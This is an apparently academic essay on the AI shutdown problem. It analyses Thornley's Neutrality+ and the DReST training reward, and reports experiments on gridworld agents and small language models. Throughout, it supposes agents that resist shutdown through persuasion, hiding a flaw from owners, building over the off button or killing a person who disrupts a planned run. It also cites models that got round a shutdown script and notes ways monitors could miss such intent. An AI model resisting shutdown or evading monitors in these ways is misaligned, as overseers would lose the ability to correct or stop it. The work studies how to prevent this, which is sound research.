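| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) | 0 (probability 0.8999) |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 (probability 0.1) | 10 (probability 0.9) | 11 (probability 0.1001) |
| Sum used by Neutrality+, with equal weights | 4 | 10 | 11 |

Timestep dominance still doesn't determine whether the agent allows shutdown. But the low-effort attempt to resist dominates the determined one, because it is equally good at the first length and better at the second. Under Neutrality+, the agent makes the low-effort attempt. It would allow shutdown only if it valued a paperclip in a long life at less than an eighth of one in a short life. Designers who want the agent to invest for the future would instead give more weight to paperclips in long lives.

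Thornley's reassurance that a feeble attempt will almost never work is weaker when the agent is influencing people, because a persuasive agent might need only one well-chosen sentence, which takes hardly any effort.

To see how this could matter, suppose an agent isn't sure whether it is powerful. If it is still running after the first timestep, it will make 12 more paperclips if it is powerful and 2 if it isn't. It has three options:

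- It can allow shutdown, which lets it make one paperclip first and gives it a 10 per cent chance of a long life, powerful or not.
- It can send a short plea, which uses up a tenth of that first paperclip. The chance of a long life is then 60 per cent if it is powerful and 10 per cent if it isn't.
- It can mount a long campaign, which uses up the whole first paperclip. The chance is then 95 per cent if it is powerful and 50 per cent if it isn't.

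The table gives the score of each option under Neutrality+, with equal weights.

| Agent's initial confidence that it is powerful | Allow | Short plea | Long campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.01 | 3.86 | 2.02 |
| 50% | 9.00 | 12.37 | 8.55 |
| 99% | 13.90 | 13.78 | 11.95 |

The middle row supports Thornley's prediction that the agent would choose the smaller effort. The plea appeals to the agent because surviving would raise its confidence that it is powerful from 50 to 86 per cent. But the plea isn't harmless, because it raises the agent's estimate of its chance of a long life from 10 to 35 per cent, and the chance is 60 per cent if the agent really is powerful. Surviving an attempt is the best evidence of power when only a powerful agent is likely to survive it, so the safeguard is weakest when a powerful agent doesn't yet know what it can do.

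The other two rows support Thornley's point that such evidence matters less to an agent that is surer of its own abilities. For such an agent, allowing shutdown is better at both lengths. Letting an agent find out how persuasive it is, under controlled conditions before deployment, could therefore make it safer in this respect, though the test would be uncomfortable to run.

Thornley also expects agents to be less certain about people than about themselves, so he expects the good news of surviving after allowing shutdown to outweigh evidence of the agent's power. In his example, that news would have to raise the agent's expected total for a long life from 3 paperclips to more than 10. His reasoning seems plausible for an agent deciding whether to break down a door. It is less convincing for persuasion, because the agent's power then depends largely on how people respond to it, and an agent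 that is unsure about people is also unsure how well it can persuade them.

A threat to stop trading with agents that resist shutdown would deter this agent only if losing the trade took away more than 7 of the 11 paperclips it expects after a successful low-effort attempt. People might struggle to carry out that threat against an agent that has just proved powerful. A trained aversion to resisting shutdown doesn't depend on how powerful people are. If the agent disliked resisting as much as losing 3.5 paperclips at each length, resisting and allowing shutdown would score equally. With any stronger aversion, it would allow shutdown.

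### Which of these would designers have to fix?

These cases differ in what the agent is trying to achieve. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent would do the same thing if doing so had no effect on shutdown.

| Case | Would the agent still do it? | What designers could change |
|---|---|---|
| Paying to persuade people not to press the button | It doesn't do it in the first place | Keep such persuasion from being free |
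| Choosing between two equally useful wordings | It would still choose at random | Add a slight aversion to the persuasive wording |
| Hiding a flaw to protect a project | Yes | Make the agent value honesty, and give people other sources of information |
| Winning a stipend that stops at shutdown | Yes | Make the agent prefer payments that don't depend on its staying on |
| Building a factory over the button | Yes | Provide several independent ways to shut it down |
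| Resisting because survival would be evidence of power | No | Let it learn its abilities beforehand, and strengthen its aversion to resisting |

In the last case, the agent does aim to interfere with shutdown, although it doesn't value a longer life. If its attempt couldn't affect whether it survived, surviving would not be evidence of its power, and the attempt would be wasted. A monitor that looked for plans to interfere with shutdown might therefore catch it, but could miss the hidden flaw, because the agent might never mention the button in its reasoning.

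Designers could teach the agent to count deceiving the owners as a serious loss, but they would then have to teach it what deception is, which would bring back the difficulty that POST was meant to avoid. Thornley's answer to recklessness was that people can stop the agent and try again. That works if the agent steals openly, but a successful deception is harder to correct because people don't know they need to stop the agent.

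## What have experiments on trained agents tested so far?

Two studies have tried to train agents that have no preference about when they shut down. The first used simple programs that collect coins on a grid, and the second used neural networks and language models. Both used a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

### How the reward works

Designers put the agent through the same environment many times in a row. The agent remembers nothing of earlier runs and can't tell which run it is in. It earns reward for doing its task well, but the reward shrinks each time it chooses a trajectory length it has already chosen. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, set the reward for collecting a coin of value c in run i at:

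λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has chosen this length in earlier runs, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at this length. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run before the discount.

Suppose there are two runs and two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects as much as it can.

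| Policy | Expected reward over two runs |
|---|---|
| Choose the same length both times | 1.949 |
| Toss a fair coin in each run | 2.001 |
| Choose one length, then the other | 2.054 |

An agent with a memory would alternate between the lengths in a fixed pattern instead of choosing at random. Without a memory, it can do no better than choose at random with equal odds each time. It also earns more by collecting more coins at whichever length it chooses. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is therefore to choose evenly between the lengths and then do as well as possible at the chosen one.

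### Two scores and a principle

The studies measure these two behaviours separately. The usefulness score is the share of the available coins that the agent collects on average, given the length of run it chose. An agent that collects the only coin within reach in a short run gets the maximum score, even if it could have collected ten in a longer run.

The neutrality score measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths. It is the Shannon entropy of the lengths, −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

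Thornley's principle of Neutrality has the same name as the score, but it is about what an agent would give up to make one length more likely. An agent could score 1 by tossing a fair coin to choose its length, and still violate the principle because it would give something up to bias the coin.

### Coins on a grid

Thornley and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, December 2025) used agents that are essentially lookup tables giving the probability of each move in each situation on the grid. In the main gridworld, shutdown comes after four timesteps unless the agent steps on a button that delays it by another four. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 if it doesn't press the button and 3 if it does.

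The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents with an ordinary reward for coins. The default agents almost always pressed the button. They averaged 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness, while the DReST agents averaged 0.995 and 0.900. The DReST agents learned to collect coins about as quickly as the default agents, because they learned about both coins and lengths from each run.

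Outside a gridworld, designers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve at each length, so they may be unable to divide by it exactly. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division in another experiment and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose the less common length at least 11 per cent of the time. This suggests that a rough estimate of m would be enough.

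These agents faced only gridworlds they had trained in, and never a choice that changed only the probability of shutdown. The study therefore measured whether the agents chose randomly, but not whether they would give anything up to stay on. Thornley and colleagues left that test to later work and suggested using buttons that only sometimes delay shutdown.

### Neural networks in unfamiliar gridworlds

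Cullen and colleagues made 976 small gridworlds by rotating, reflecting and shifting 34 originals. They trained neural networks on these and tested the networks on different gridworlds. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, with five agents for each combination of algorithm and reward.

| | Neutrality on new gridworlds | Usefulness on new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
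| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The researchers were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful than the default agents. With PPO, the default agents had scored higher on the training gridworlds (0.947 against 0.886), so they seem to have overfit to them. Cullen and colleagues think that choosing at random helped the DReST agents avoid this. Greenblatt had worried that running an agent through the same environment so often would cause this kind of overfitting, but here it did not.

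The neutrality scores are harder to interpret because they are averages. An agent would score roughly 0.75 if it split its choices about 79 to 21 in every gridworld, but also if it split them evenly in three quarters of the gridworlds and showed no randomness in the rest. Thornley's argument requires only some randomness, but in every case where the agent has a choice of lengths. Variety in training clearly helped. In a shorter experiment with PPO, agents trained on only the 34 original gridworlds scored 0.524 on new ones, while those trained on all 976 scored 0.805.

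### Language models choosing between lengths

In June 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In a typical training prompt, the model has to write a policy memo. It can keep the default shutdown time or request a longer run, and it can do better or worse work in either case. The training set had 2,048 such prompts, and the 500 test prompts used other kinds of task.

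Before training, Qwen gave the longer run a probability of 0.995 and Llama gave it 0.789. After training, these probabilities were 0.487 and 0.502, and both models almost never chose the worse work. Their neutrality scores of 0.998 and 0.999 are so close to the maximum that both models must have split their probability nearly evenly between the longer and shorter runs on almost every prompt.

Wentworth supposed in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* that no one-dimensional reward could produce a preference gap. An earlier experiment by Cullen and colleagues, with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, is some evidence against this. In its test prompts, the longer life brought between 1 and 25 more in coins, and the model still scored 0.966 for neutrality. An indifferent agent would have stopped choosing at random as soon as one option improved.

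But in Wentworth's sense, an agent has a gap between two options if it won't trade either for the other. Choosing at random between two options on a list doesn't test whether the agent would refuse those trades.

The smaller model wrote its answer first and its reasons afterwards. When it chose the longer life, it wrote that the button gave access to a more valuable coin. When it chose the shorter one, it sometimes wrote that pressing the button would bring no immediate advantage. A more reflective model that believed such explanations might try to make its choices consistent.

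### Would the models give something up for more time?

Cullen and colleagues also tested the principle of Neutrality directly. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor and can spend time changing the odds of shutdown.

| | Leave the odds alone | Change the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Score if shutdown comes early | 4 (probability 0.6) | 3 (probability 0.3) |
| Score if shutdown comes late | 9 (probability 0.4) | 8 (probability 0.7) |
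| Overall expectation | 6.0 | 6.5 |

This is another version of the paperclip agent's choice between Allow and Resist. The models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, so these 500 prompts differed from their training data in both structure and subject.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of changing the odds | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
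| Share of prompts where changing them was the likelier choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

This is the best evidence so far for the step from random choice to Neutrality. If training had only made the models more random, their probabilities would have moved towards 0.5. Instead, Qwen's went past 0.5, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further.

The models still don't satisfy the principle, which requires an agent to leave the odds alone every time. If Llama faced ten such choices, with a 0.227 probability of changing the odds in each, it would have a 92 per cent chance of changing them at least once. A developer could nearly eliminate the problem on these prompts by having the model always take its most likely option. But the model would then also choose the same length every time, so its choices would no longer look like those of an agent with a gap.

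It is also unclear what rule the models learned. In further tests, Qwen favoured changing the odds when this raised its score at both lengths and was nearly indifferent when it changed neither score, which is roughly what Neutrality predicts. Llama was reluctant even when changing the odds would have raised its score at both lengths. It may have learned to leave shutdown alone, or even to prefer shorter lives. The main test can't distinguish these possibilities, because changing the odds always made late shutdown more likely. Prompts that offered earlier shutdown in exchange for a lower score would help distinguish them.

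Llama's mistake might make it safer in one respect. An agent that simply avoids interfering with shutdown would not build the free robot that acts on good news, but an agent that follows timestep dominance would.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the "before" models had no fine-tuning on these tasks, so part of the change could come from practice with similar prompts and not from DReST. The experiment with Llama-3.2-3B had a better control, a copy fine-tuned with an ordinary reward. Its prompts stated explicitly that the model could influence the human overseer who decides when to shut it down. The control chose to do so 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent, which is a large drop but about what a model choosing at random would score.

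### Choosing a length once and then defending it

A commenter on Thornley's 2024 post argued that this kind of reward can encourage the wrong kind of randomness. Suppose the agent will reach a point where it can either stop or carry on for ten more timesteps. It can get more reward by picking a length at random at the start and planning the whole run around it. If it has picked the longer run and somebody is going to disrupt its plans, it will kill that person. Over many runs, it will still choose each length about half the time.

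Thornley accepted the point and compared it to the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never leaves a rational decision-maker worse off. An agent that makes its random choice early knows sooner what to prepare for. But he replied that designers could detect the problem by checking the network's final layer, which shows how strongly the agent favours each action at each timestep. If the agent was no longer choosing at random when it reached the decision, they could train it directly to favour stopping and continuing equally at that point.

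This would remove much of the benefit of planning early, since the agent could no longer count on the length it had planned for. But it works only where designers know which step decides the length. In a gridworld, that is the step onto the button, but in ordinary work an agent might affect its shutdown time through dozens of small actions, none of which looks like a choice between stopping and continuing.

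The neutrality and usefulness scores can't reveal the problem, because an agent that chose a length at random and then removed every threat to it would get perfect scores on both. The tests in which a model can change the odds are more informative. A model that had secretly settled on a long life half the time would change the odds in about half of cases. This fits the smaller Llama, which changed them in 47 per cent of cases, but Qwen and the larger Llama did so less often. Even so, each model made only one choice per prompt, so it had no chance to form a plan and then defend it.

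### What the usefulness score leaves out

Thorstad thinks the usefulness score doesn't reflect what is lost by training agents with DReST. He describes a gridworld where an agent can collect one coin in two timesteps, or press a button and collect both coins in five. An agent that randomises between these lengths gets the maximum usefulness score, although it collects fewer coins on average than one that always presses the button. As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

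His criticism is right about the gridworlds, but an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths never loses more than half of what it would collect by always choosing the better one. Neither study has tested Thornley's view that deployed agents would still invest for the future. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how much such agents achieve overall, without adjusting for length.

Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions about shutdown resistance from one study of one task, and the same caution applies to evidence that training prevents it. He reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models worked through maths problems and learned that their next request would trigger a shutdown script. Three leading models got round the script between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Cullen and colleagues' models chose from lists of options, so we don't know what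 they would do if they met a real shutdown script.

### A test of whether the gaps last

The two studies mostly test whether training can produce the gaps and whether the gaps carry over to new situations. Neither lets an agent alter its own preferences, bind its future self or train a successor. The overseer prompts come closest to testing manipulation, but the model only has to pick a letter, not persuade anyone. Each prompt also stands alone, so no model faced a series of offers that could exploit its gaps or gradually close them. No one trained a DReST model further with an ordinary reward, which would test Greenblatt's worry that later training could replace a model's early preferences.

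Researchers could test self-modification by having a model run a simulated paperclip business in two stages. In the first, the model could submit a real fine-tuning job that would make its second-stage version maximise the expected number of paperclips. The second stage would use either the choice between Allow and Resist or the earlier example in which the agent learns how much wire it has. The table shows what three kinds of agent would do when submitting the job loses a given number of paperclips at each length.

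| Second stage | Price of the job | Agent following Neutrality+ | Agent maximising expected paperclips | Agent that avoids interfering with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow or Resist | 0 | Declines | Submits | Declines |
| Wire | 0.1 | Submits | Submits | Declines |
| Wire | 0.4 | Declines | Submits | Declines |

If Thornley is right that the disposition generalises, a DReST model should behave like the first agent. If Greenblatt is right that the disposition won't carry over to such unfamiliar choices, the model should submit about as many jobs as a copy trained with an ordinary reward. A model that submitted the job at 0.1 and declined it at 0.4 would be strong evidence for the theory, but also a warning, because the model would have given up its gaps for a small gain. Researchers would first have to check that the model could predict what its modified self would do, since otherwise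 it might decline the job only because it hadn't understood the offer.

With small changes, the same set-up could test other disagreements. To test Wentworth and Lorell's argument, researchers could offer the model a series of swaps and let it pay a little beforehand for a contract that filled the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell would expect it to sign if the contract brought a large enough improvement. Thornley would expect a model that could plan ahead to get the same results without paying. Researchers could also test successors by letting the model train a helper and making an obedient helper slightly harder to train than one that resists shutdown. A model that followed timestep dominance would train the one that resists, unless it had also learned to value obedient helpers.

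To test for manipulation, researchers could have the model write a report on a project with a hidden flaw. The reader would control the shutdown button in half the runs, and someone who never saw the report would control it in the rest. An agent that wanted more time would write more persuasively when the reader had the button. A POST-agent wouldn't put extra effort into persuading that reader, but if Greenblatt is right, it might hide the flaw whether or not the reader had the button.
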